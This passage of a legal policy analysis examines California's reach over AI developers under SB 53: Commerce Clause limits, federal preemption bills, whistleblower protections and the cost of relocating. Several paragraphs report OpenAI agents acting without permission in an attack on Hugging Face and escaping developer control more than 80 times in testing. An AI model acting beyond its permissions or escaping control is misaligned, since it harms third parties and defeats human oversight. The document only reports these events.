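The same disagreement matters for a company headquartered in California. On Graber's reasoning, the state couldn't regulate a test that Anthropic designed and ran entirely in London just because its head office is in San Francisco. On Reinhardt's, the state might be able to impose some duties on Anthropic as a resident. Graber's opinion is the law in the Ninth Circuit, so a headquarters alone adds little to the state's constitutional power. That power comes from the work people do in California, which for OpenAI and Anthropic includes most decisions about testing.

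*Ross* has weakened Graber's reasoning, because she relied on a 1989 beer-pricing decision that Gorsuch later explained as a discrimination case. Her result may well survive, though. She distinguished the royalty from laws on sales inside California that affect producers elsewhere, such as the state's ban on foie gras, and the pork law is also of that kind. In a footnote, Gorsuch also distinguished an older case about transactions between people with no connection to the state that regulated them. The Supreme Court declined to review the art case in January 2016, according to SCOTUSblog's *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's, Inc*, but that refusal doesn't mean the justices agreed with the decision.

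### The same rule in San Francisco and in Texas

Suppose California required an outside monitor to be present whenever a developer tests a model's ability to hack computers. Applied to a laboratory in San Francisco, the rule would govern what people do in California, much as a workplace safety law does, and it wouldn't discriminate against out-of-state businesses. The developer could complain under *Pike* that delays hurt its customers in Ohio, but much of the direct cost would fall on Californian businesses, which can lobby in Sacramento more easily than Iowa's pig farmers can. California hosts the AI producers, whereas it buys a great deal of pork and produces little of it, which troubled Justice Brett Kavanaugh, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court holds that California pork regulations do not violate the dormant*.

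If a developer trains, tests and works wholly in Texas but sells in California, whether California can regulate its testing depends on how the legislature writes the rule. A ban on selling models in California that were tested without a monitor would resemble the pork law and would probably survive. The developer could avoid the ban by not selling to Californians.

The hypothetical company's best argument would be about the burden on its business outside California. A pig farmer can in principle keep a separate herd for California, but a developer trains one model for everybody. If the monitors cost the company $100 million a year and California supplies 6% of its revenue, $94 million of that cost relates to business elsewhere. The state could reply that the farm groups lost despite a similar imbalance, and that Californians use the model too.

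If California instead requires a monitor at every test, the rule also covers a model that the Texan developer never offers to Californians. The art case is then the closer precedent, and the state would probably lose. California could argue that a model that escapes from a laboratory in Austin can attack a hospital in Fresno. But the same argument would let every state regulate every laboratory in the country, so a court would be reluctant to accept it.

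The rule for San Francisco laboratories is therefore the safest, followed by the condition of sale. So location leverage has a firmer constitutional basis than market-access leverage, but a narrower reach. A company can escape a rule about tests in California by moving its testing team, which would cost much less than *R*, the cost of moving everyone. It can't escape a condition of sale that way.

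California could protect itself by writing the two rules in separate clauses. The part of the royalty act on sales inside California survived the Ninth Circuit's decision because it was separate from the part on sales elsewhere, and because the legislature had said that one part could remain in force without the other. SB 53's main duties have no separate out-of-state clause to strike out, so a court that wanted to narrow them would have to read a limit into the law.

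### What challengers and defenders argue

In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over its AI discrimination law. It objected that the law covered any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever it was developed or used, and that the law burdened interstate trade too heavily, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. After *Ross*, the interstate trade argument is weak against a law about systems used on Coloradans and stronger against duties for systems with no users in the state.

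Industry groups also argue that 50 sets of rules are unworkable. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said on 1 December that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Conflicting duties could support a *Pike* claim, but the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly overlap, and a company can usually comply with all of them by meeting the strictest.

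Defenders answer that states have always regulated dangerous products and that Congress can step in if the resulting laws cause problems. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy". In *Ross*, Gorsuch urged extreme caution before judges strike down a state law that doesn't discriminate, which supports the defenders' view.

Free speech gives companies another line of attack. xAI sued over AB 2013, California's training-data law, arguing that it compelled the company to speak and exposed its trade secrets. In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the law helps people choose between models on the market. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to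 reverse him on 18 November, and the court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Bernal's reasoning works well for a law about products on sale. A company ordered to publish a framework for models that no customer uses would have a better free-speech argument. SB 53's regular summaries of internal use are less open to a free-speech challenge because companies send them to a state office in confidence.

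### The executive order and its task force

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department created the task force on 9 January. The memo creating it lists unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce among the grounds for suing, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

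The order can't override a state law by itself. For federal law to displace state law, which is called preemption, there normally has to be an act of Congress or a rule that Congress authorised. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts the order with the Clean Air Act's limits on state car standards, which Congress imposed. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as partly preempted, but the privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to do this.

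The Justice Department does not appear to have sued California over its AI laws by early December 2026. Its best-known move was joining xAI's case against Colorado in April, where it argued that the state's law violated equal protection. That argument concerned how Colorado's law dealt with race and sex, so it would be of little use against SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk. A suit against SB 53 would probably have to rely on the Commerce Clause or free speech, and the Commerce Clause argument would be weak where the law is applied to developers in San Francisco.

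Political pressure may have achieved more than litigation. Fiefia's frontier AI bill in Utah used SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. In February the White House told the state's Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, although a House committee had approved it without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Each state that does not copy SB 53 leaves developers with less to lose by ignoring such rules. California has less reason to give in to such pressure because its Democratic leaders have campaigned on regulating AI.

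### The bills in Congress

The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Nearly a year later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI systems, but would have let them regulate how the systems are used. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have faced independent audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

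Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It would bar states from putting "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and of the New York and Illinois acts. One could argue from the word "new" alone that duties already in force would survive.

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which a state law would remain in force if it protected people more than the federal one. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

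Unless both houses pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Trahan will have to reintroduce it. It would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house (290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes). Lau and colleagues forecast at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats. A floor that left Illinois's audits in place would fit badly with the "minimally burdensome national standard" that the White House asked for in March. Federal preemption of SB 53 therefore looks unlikely in the next few months, though a compromise later in 2027 is possible.

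### What preemption would leave standing

Preemption would not change *M*, the profit a developer would lose by leaving the Californian market, or *R*, but it would stop the state from using them to enforce particular rules. The June draft would have weakened location leverage most, because it would have banned state rules on development, including rules for work done in San Francisco, which are the safest under the dormant Commerce Clause. California could still have regulated how people use chatbots.

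The FRONTIER Act as introduced would forbid less. It expressly preserves generally applicable law, rules for companies that deploy AI, protections for minors, and the conditions states set when they buy AI. California already uses its purchasing power. In March 2026, Newsom told state agencies to recommend new certifications that would require companies seeking state contracts to explain their safeguards against misuse, according to *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (Fredly, 2026).

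Generally applicable law includes most employment, charity and consumer law. California protects whistleblowers in every industry, and its Attorney General supervises charities whether or not they own an AI company. Some of these powers depend on people or assets being in the state, while consumer law can also reach a Texas company that misleads Californians. Both kinds of leverage would therefore survive in part.

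California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an early test of how far the state can use general law against AI developers. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over its models' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which mentions AI. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public and lacked proper safeguards when testing models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

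The fines would be small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. An injunction would matter far more, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models before release, which SB 53 doesn't provide for.

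The same suit would be harder to bring against a developer whose staff did all their testing in Texas. *Sullivan v. Oracle* limited the unfair competition law, so Bonta would have to rely on statements that misled Californians or on harm inside the state.

A clause that preserves general law also doesn't protect every use of that law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag even though the federal car safety act preserved such claims. The suit conflicted with a federal rule that let carmakers choose other restraints. If the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced and a California judge then ordered OpenAI to hire outside auditors, the company could argue that the order amounted to a forbidden state audit rule. That argument would be much weaker under Trahan's revised version, which would allow stricter state audit rules.

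## What whistleblower law reaches through employees in California

A judge can't order OpenAI to change how it tests models without evidence of how it tests them now. SB 53 doesn't let California's officials inspect models, so they depend on employees to speak up when a developer's own risk summary is wrong. How freely an employer can punish those employees depends mainly on where they work. A developer that sold to Californians from Austin might have no employees in California for the state to protect.

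### The general law

California Labor Code section 1102.5 applies to every industry. It bars employers from adopting rules that stop employees from giving information about a violation to a government agency, a superior or a colleague who can investigate (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). It also bars retaliation against employees who do so or who testify in a public investigation. An OpenAI employee who gave the Attorney General evidence about the Hugging Face attack could rely on this section.

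Section 1102.5 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the information she reports shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation, even if she is wrong about the law. It doesn't protect her for reporting a danger, however serious, that she has no reasonable cause to believe is illegal.

SB 53 did not change section 1102.5, but it gave employees much more to report. Before 2026, a developer that hid a worrying test result might have broken no law. A large developer now breaks California law if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, ignores its own published framework or fails to report a critical safety incident. Any of its employees in California can report these violations, whatever their job. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats this wider range of reportable violations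 as the act's major success for whistleblowers.

The general law also forbids employers from punishing an employee because a relative blew the whistle, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. SB 53 has no such rule. The Institute notes that both partners in Bay Area couples often work in AI, so the older rule could matter a lot.

### Extra protection for safety staff

SB 53's own whistleblower rules, which begin at section 1107 of the Labor Code, protect covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (quoted from FindLaw). Nobody knows yet how many people that includes. A court could limit it to the team that tests for catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it could also include information-security staff, because a critical safety incident under these rules includes a theft of model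 weights that causes loss of property. The act's separate definition for incident reports requires death or injury in such a case.

Under section 1107.1, a covered employee may report that the developer has violated SB 53's safety and reporting rules, which any employee could already do under the general law. The section adds a right for covered employees to report "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law.

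She may take either report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The act doesn't define "federal authority," and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, thinks it's unclear whether a member of Congress would count. The list doesn't include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own reports, though an employee can report a violation to the office under section 1102.5.

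Under these rules, a covered employee may report a danger before anyone gets hurt. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the rules mostly protect employees only after someone has died or suffered an injury, but that seems to confuse two definitions. The term "critical safety incident" mostly describes harm that has already happened, but section 1107 uses it only to help define who is a covered employee.

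Large developers must give anyone who reports through their anonymous internal channel a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report.

A covered employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that her information shows a danger or a violation, but to sue over retaliation she needs reasonable cause for that belief, which is a stricter test. The Institute points out that an employee with an honest but poorly founded worry may therefore use the channel as the law intends, and then have no claim under section 1107.1 if her manager identifies her and fires her. Identifying her might not be difficult if, for example, only three people ran the test that her anonymous report describes. The act doesn't expressly forbid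 the company to look for the author.

The Institute's January 2026 count, which listed OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer, is out of date. SpaceX bought xAI in February, and because the revenue test counts affiliates' revenue, the purchase probably required xAI to run an anonymous reporting channel too.

### Proof, penalties and court orders

An employee who sues rarely has direct proof that the company fired her for speaking up, so Section 1107.1 divides the burden of proof, much as the general law does. She has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the decision. The developer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons. Suppose a company fires an evaluator two weeks after she reports a danger and says the reason was poor performance. She wins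 if the jury finds that her report contributed and thinks it only slightly more likely than not that the company would have fired her for poor performance anyway.

Before trial, a court can also order the developer to stop retaliating if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. It must consider whether other covered employees would be afraid to speak without the order. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. A fired evaluator could in principle return to work while her case continues, although the developer may still discipline her for something unrelated.

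The fines for retaliation are less impressive. The Attorney General's penalties of up to $1 million don't appear to apply to it, although Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) mentions them alongside the employee's right to sue. National Law Review lists what they cover, such as missing documents, false statements about compliance and unreported incidents. A developer might still face one if it broke a promise in its published framework not to retaliate. Otherwise the relevant fine is the general law's maximum of $10,000 per violation, which the hypothetical company, with annual revenue of $40 billion, takes in about every eight seconds.

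A private lawsuit is a bigger threat. An evaluator who earns $600,000 a year, the average assumed for the company's Bay Area staff, and needs two years to find a similar job loses $1.2 million in pay. Luskin objects that section 1107.1 mentions lawyers' fees and court orders but not back pay or damages, though the section lets employees use other remedies. Under section 1102.5, an employer may have to reinstate a whistleblower and pay her lost wages, according to CSU Dominguez Hills' *Whistleblower Protection Act*. That helps an evaluator who reported a violation, but one who reported only a danger would probably have to add a claim that the company fired her in violation of public policy, a kind of claim California's courts have long allowed.

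### One concealed risk and five employees

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco tests its new model and finds that it can give expert-level help with a nerve agent that could kill hundreds of people. Managers release the model anyway and publish a safety report that calls the results reassuring. Five people who work for the company learn what the test found.

| Who knows | Protected for reporting the danger alone? | Protected for reporting the false statement? |
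| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety evaluator employed in San Francisco | Yes, under section 1107.1 | Yes, under both laws |
| Software engineer employed in San Francisco, with no safety duties | No | Yes, under section 1102.5 |
| Freelance safety tester in San Francisco | Only if a court treats her as an employee | Only if a court treats her as an employee |
| Safety tester supplied by a staffing agency in San Francisco | Unclear | Probably, under section 1102.5 |
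| Safety evaluator employed in London | Probably not by California, but possibly by Britain | Probably not by California, but possibly by Britain |

The evaluator and the engineer in San Francisco seem equally safe here because the company has broken the law. If the safety report had described the test honestly and the company's framework had allowed the release, there would be no false statement to report. The evaluator could still warn the Attorney General about the danger, but the engineer would do so at his own risk. If the nerve agent could have killed only 40 people, the danger would fall below the act's threshold, and the evaluator would lose her extra protection too.

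The final text of SB 53 protects only employees. Accounts differ on whether it also covers contractors, probably because earlier versions of the bill did. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the removal of contractors among the changes Wiener accepted to address opponents' concerns.

California generally presumes that a worker is an employee, even if the company calls her a contractor. To overcome that presumption, the company must show that she works free of its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent business of her own. The law makes exceptions for some professionals. A freelancer who spends every week in a developer's office, testing its models before release, has a good argument that she is an employee.

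The agency tester's case is different because she already has an employer. Section 1102.5 also treats some companies as employers of the agency workers they use, so it probably forbids the developer from punishing her for reporting a violation. SB 53's own rules contain no such clause. An outside evaluation company has the least protection, because a developer that dislikes its findings can stop hiring it.

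The London evaluator would do better to rely on British law. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose a danger to anyone's health or safety, or a breach of a legal obligation, if they reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. The obligation may arise under foreign law, so a violation of SB 53 could count. She qualifies most easily by telling her employer or an approved British regulator. If she goes straight to California's Attorney General, she must meet stricter conditions, such as having reason to fear that her employer will punish her or destroy the evidence.

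### Why the place of work matters

Section 1107.1 doesn't say that a covered employee must work in California. It requires developers to post a notice of employees' rights in "any workplace" they maintain and to notify remote workers, again without specifying a location. Courts therefore have to decide whether the section reaches employees outside California, and two California Supreme Court decisions offer the best guidance.

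In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the court applied California's overtime law to instructors visiting from other states. It reasoned partly that employers could otherwise replace Californians with cheaper workers from elsewhere. But it warned that other employment rules, such as those on pay slips or holiday, might not apply to visitors in the same way.

In *Ward v. United Airlines* (2020), pilots and flight attendants who lived in California claimed that United's pay slips lacked information that state law required. United has its headquarters in Chicago, and the crews spent most of their working time in the air outside California. The court held that the law covers people who do most of their work in California. It also covers people who don't work mainly in any one state, if they do some of their work in California and the base where they report for work is there. Coverage doesn't depend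 on where the company has its headquarters or where the employee lives.

If courts apply the same test to whistleblowers, California law protects a researcher who works four days a week in San Francisco, even if she lives in Nevada. It also protects one who splits her time between several places but reports to the San Francisco office. It probably doesn't protect a Londoner who visits that office for a month, although she could cite *Sullivan* if the company fired her during the visit over a report she had made there.

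Her argument would be weaker once she had gone home. She could still say that managers in San Francisco decided to fire her, and trial courts have sometimes let people who work outside California pursue discrimination claims on that basis. But the unfair competition ruling in *Sullivan* suggests that a California headquarters alone won't bring foreign staff under the whistleblower rules. Neither *Sullivan* nor *Ward* was about retaliation, so a court could rule differently.

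The court's tests in *Sullivan* and *Ward* were based mainly on where people worked, although the Institute for Law & AI describes the Labor Code as covering only employees whose contracts are under Californian law. The contract can matter, but California limits an employer's ability to choose a more favorable law for itself. For example, a Texan parent company can't simply write Texas law into the contracts of its researchers in Palo Alto. An employee who lives and works in California can generally cancel a term that would deprive her of Californian protection in a dispute that arises there, unless her own lawyer negotiated it.

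Protected employees can also tell California about events elsewhere. If an engineer in San Francisco reads the results of a test in London and sees that the company has misdescribed them in its published safety report, California's general whistleblower law protects her when she tells the Attorney General. The state can therefore learn things about a developer's foreign laboratories that it wouldn't learn from regulating sales alone.

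### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, later told a Senate committee that the agreement also barred employees from telling anyone they had signed it, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

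Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that soon after leaving, he publicly alleged that he had seen a violation of the company's internal safety protocols, and that he supported SB 1047 partly because it would have protected whistleblowers, including contractors. After the agreements became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

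SB 53 would prevent only part of this from happening again. It bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop a covered employee from making a protected report, so a promise never to speak to the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk would be unlawful. It doesn't forbid a promise never to criticise the company in the press, because it doesn't protect disclosures to the press. Kokotajlo would also have had to show that his governance job made him a covered employee. California's ban on non-compete agreements at least lets people like him work for a rival.

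### Objections to the narrow coverage

The expert panel that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. Early drafts of SB 53 also included board members and company officers. The legislature removed all of these groups in amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final vote, according to the San Francisco Public Press. When the newspaper asked Wiener why, he said he couldn't recall the details.

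Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version by saying that the companies worried about their trade secrets and that protecting too many people might lead to more unfair use of the protections. Those concerns are a weaker reason to exclude contractors than they would be to leave leaks to newspapers unprotected, because the law protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company. The public can't obtain a covered employee's report under the state's public records law, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* notes, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report on.

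Another advantage of the narrow definition, according to the Institute, is that safety staff are best placed to judge a catastrophic risk, so their reports should be better informed. But developers often hire contractors to attack their models and look for dangerous abilities, and these contractors may know more about a particular risk than most permanent safety staff.

Critics also think the act's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is too high, and Luskin argues that an employee would struggle to prove that a danger exceeds it. The burden is somewhat lighter than she suggests, because the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that it does. But employees who fear that a model will kill people still have to estimate how many to know whether the law protects them. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and dangers to public safety, with no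 such minimum.

Some dangers don't count as catastrophic risks under SB 53, whatever their scale. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so one that criminals closely direct might not. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), a guide from a Californian legal publisher, may therefore overstate the law's reach in concluding that it protects a hypothetical security analyst who discovers that people are using a model to launch automated attacks on critical infrastructure.

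OpenAI's agents acted without permission in the Hugging Face attack, but an employee who warned of it beforehand would have needed reason to expect harm above the threshold to be protected. The general whistleblower law would probably have helped her more, because breaking into another company's computers can be a crime and she could have argued that she reasonably believed OpenAI was about to break the law. Her case would have been easier if she had reported the break-in after it happened.

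Together, the two laws leave fewer gaps than SB 53's critics sometimes suggest, because employees outside the safety team can still report violations. Contractors remain a gap, but California could protect those who work in the state without raising new questions about its power over events elsewhere.

### Use of the rules so far

Nobody appears to have filed a public lawsuit under section 1107.1 between January and early December 2026. Employees may still have used it, because reports to the Attorney General are confidential and many employment disputes go to private arbitration, which SB 53 allows. The first official figures should come from the Attorney General, who must send the legislature a yearly report, starting 1 January 2027, with anonymized totals of the reports he has reviewed.

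A lawsuit against xAI shows what the older law can do. Devin Kim, an engineer, sued the company and SpaceX in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that xAI fired him on 15 September 2025 because he had complained repeatedly about the safety of its chatbot, Grok. He says he warned that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and later found that it discriminated against some racial groups. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*.

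xAI fired Kim before SB 53 took effect, so he relies mainly on section 1102.5 and has to connect his warnings to violations of existing law. His lawyers cite a federal statute on sharing information about weapons, California's consumer laws and a state policy against discrimination by AI. That policy, as the complaint quotes it, looks more like a statement of principle than a duty on companies. Kim has better evidence on timing. He alleges that he briefed Elon Musk on his findings three days before he lost his job, and he also sues under a law that presumes retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a protected report.

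SB 53 would have made parts of Kim's case easier had it been in force. He joined the safety team full time in July 2025, so he would very likely have been a covered employee from then on. Before that he ran research tools, and xAI could have argued that he had no responsibility for critical safety incidents. His warnings about biological weapons could have qualified as reports of a catastrophic danger even if he didn't name a law that xAI had broken. His findings about racial bias would not have qualified.

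The complaint also alleges that his supervisor misrepresented a model in August 2025 to avoid safety tests required by the European Union. Section 1102.5 protects reports about violations of American law, so an employee who reported only this misrepresentation would probably also need to show that the company might have broken an American law.

Kim worked in Palo Alto, where xAI has its headquarters, and the complaint uses both facts to bring the case before a local court. xAI's parent is a Texas company, but this makes little difference to his main claims.

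### Proposals to protect more people

The expert panel that reported to Newsom on 18 November 2026 recommended extending California's AI whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. In the nerve-agent example, this would help the freelance tester most, because she would no longer have to persuade a court that she was really an employee.

Former employees can't be fired, but they need protection from a former employer that may sue them, withhold their shares or warn other employers about them. Existing law forbids a new employer to punish them for blowing the whistle in an earlier job, as CSU Dominguez Hills explains. Its protection against the old employer is less certain. The panel's recommendation can't help anyone until the legislature passes it, and the legislature would still have to decide whether it covers former employees who now live in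 another state.

A federal bill would make where an employee works matter much less. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Luskin, it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report, in good faith, a possible violation or an AI security vulnerability. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and it would stop companies from forcing these disputes into arbitration. California could not easily do that itself, because federal arbitration law overrides most state bans.

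An evaluator in Austin would then have the same federal protection as one in San Francisco. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

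## What it would cost a developer to leave, and what leaving would change

An evaluator who follows her employer from San Francisco to Austin loses most of California's protection, but she can refuse to go. *R*, the cost of moving a company out of the state, depends mainly on how many employees refuse to move and how long the company takes to recover. Both depend on what keeps people in the Bay Area.

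### Why the companies cluster

The leading developers recruit from the same small pool of researchers, many of whom already live within an hour of San Francisco. Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley train more of them every year. Investors who specialise in technology start-ups have offices nearby and like to meet the founders they fund. Researchers can change employers without moving house, and a new company can hire a whole team without paying anyone to relocate, advantages that grow as more companies come to the area for them.

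The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) cited a Brookings report that put San Francisco, San Jose and Los Angeles among the ten American regions best equipped to launch large AI businesses. No other state had more than one region on the list. When Newsom signed SB 53 that September, his office said Bay Area companies had received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups in 2024. A few very large investments in companies such as OpenAI and xAI account for much of that money, so the figure partly reflects where the largest developers are.

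California law also makes it easy to change jobs. Section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions, such as for owners who sell a company. An employer in San Francisco can't stop a researcher from joining a rival, although she may not take its trade secrets. In 2008 the California Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restrictions, and since 2024 the state has treated non-compete agreements as void even if the employee signed them outside California. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and an enforceable non-compete could have delayed them.

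The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston. Massachusetts let employers enforce non-competes, so people there carried less knowledge from one company to the next. The economists Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of this argument in 2006. They found that computer workers changed employers more often in Silicon Valley and elsewhere in California than in clusters outside the state, which fits an explanation based on state law. But the ban dates from 1872, long before California had a computer industry, and it also covers places like Fresno that didn't become technology centers, so it probably strengthened the cluster but didn't create it.

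A developer that moved to Texas could ask its staff to sign non-competes, because courts there enforce reasonable ones. This might help it keep more of its researchers, but it would have to offer more to recruits, who could avoid a non-compete by taking a job in San Francisco.

### What researchers gain from working near each other

In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), the Berkeley economist Enrico Moretti used patent records to follow 109,846 inventors and tried to measure how much a cluster adds to the work of the people in it. The ten largest computer science clusters contained 69% of the country's inventors in that field.

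Moretti found that inventors' patents increased in number and quality after they moved to a city with more inventors in their field, and not before. He compared each inventor's output before and after the move because the best inventors might simply choose to live in big clusters. His main estimate is an elasticity of about 0.07, which means that doubling the size of a cluster raises an inventor's yearly patents by about 5%.

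He also studied Rochester, New York, where Kodak's decline cut the size of the high-tech cluster by about half. Inventors at other companies in the city then produced about a fifth fewer patents, relative to inventors elsewhere. This loss is roughly four times what the main estimate predicts. Cluster size may matter more than that estimate suggests, or Rochester's wider economic troubles may have hurt its inventors in other ways.

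If Austin's AI cluster were a tenth the size of the Bay Area's, Moretti's main estimate would imply that people who moved there would produce about 15% fewer patents. That is only a rough guide to what an AI developer would lose. Moretti's data end in 2007, before video calls and shared code made remote work easier, and AI laboratories care more about models than patents. A large developer would also bring part of its cluster with it.

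### Changed addresses and moved staff

Companies that have moved their headquarters out of California have often kept much of their workforce there. Tesla moved its head office from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021 but kept its car factory in Fremont, and in 2023 it opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. Its California workforce has grown since the move, according to LAist. LAist also describes another company that moved to Texas in 2020 and still had about 3,600 employees in California, compared with 3,700 in Texas. Oracle moved its head office from Redwood City to Austin in December 2020 and let many of its staff choose where to work. The Los Angeles Times lists Oracle among the companies that have kept operations in California, along with SpaceX, which is still Hawthorne's largest employer.

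Chevron's move from San Ramon to Houston is closer to a real transfer of staff. The oil company said in 2024 that its corporate jobs would follow the head office over five years, while staff supporting its California operations would stay. It had about 2,000 employees in San Ramon and already about 7,000 in Houston, so those who moved would join a larger office in a city with many oil engineers. No American city outside the Bay Area offers a frontier AI developer an equivalent, though Seattle, with Microsoft and Amazon, probably comes nearest.

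Beyond these famous cases, the outflow of headquarters was small but growing. *Are Company Headquarters Leaving California?* (Bohn, Neumark and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), reports a net loss of 789 headquarters between 2011 and 2021, or 1.9% of the total. The number leaving each year rose from about 150 to more than 200, while the number arriving fell from almost 140 to just under 70. The state lost about 77,600 headquarters jobs this way, 3.7% of all such jobs. Companies that moved kept their other Californian branches and did not appear to shrink them any more than companies that stayed.

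Far more headquarters opened (7,250) or closed (12,700) in California over the decade than moved away. PPIC corrected some of the brief's statistics in July 2026 but kept its conclusions, so these figures are only a rough guide. The Los Angeles Times gives PPIC's number of new companies as 23,800, which may reflect the correction or a wider definition, but by either count new companies greatly outnumber the ones that left. PPIC's technical appendix explains that it counts a relocation whenever a headquarters changes state, so its count of moves doesn't separate companies that moved everyone from those that changed little except the address.

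The Bay Area Council Economic Institute, a think tank, concluded in August 2024 that moving a company's headquarters out of California suppresses its hiring in the state, according to Comstock's *Are businesses really fleeing California*. The institute compared hiring at Tesla, Hewlett-Packard, Snowflake and Charles Schwab after their moves. This slower effect need not contradict Bohn and colleagues, because a company can keep its existing Californian offices open while putting more of its new jobs in Texas.

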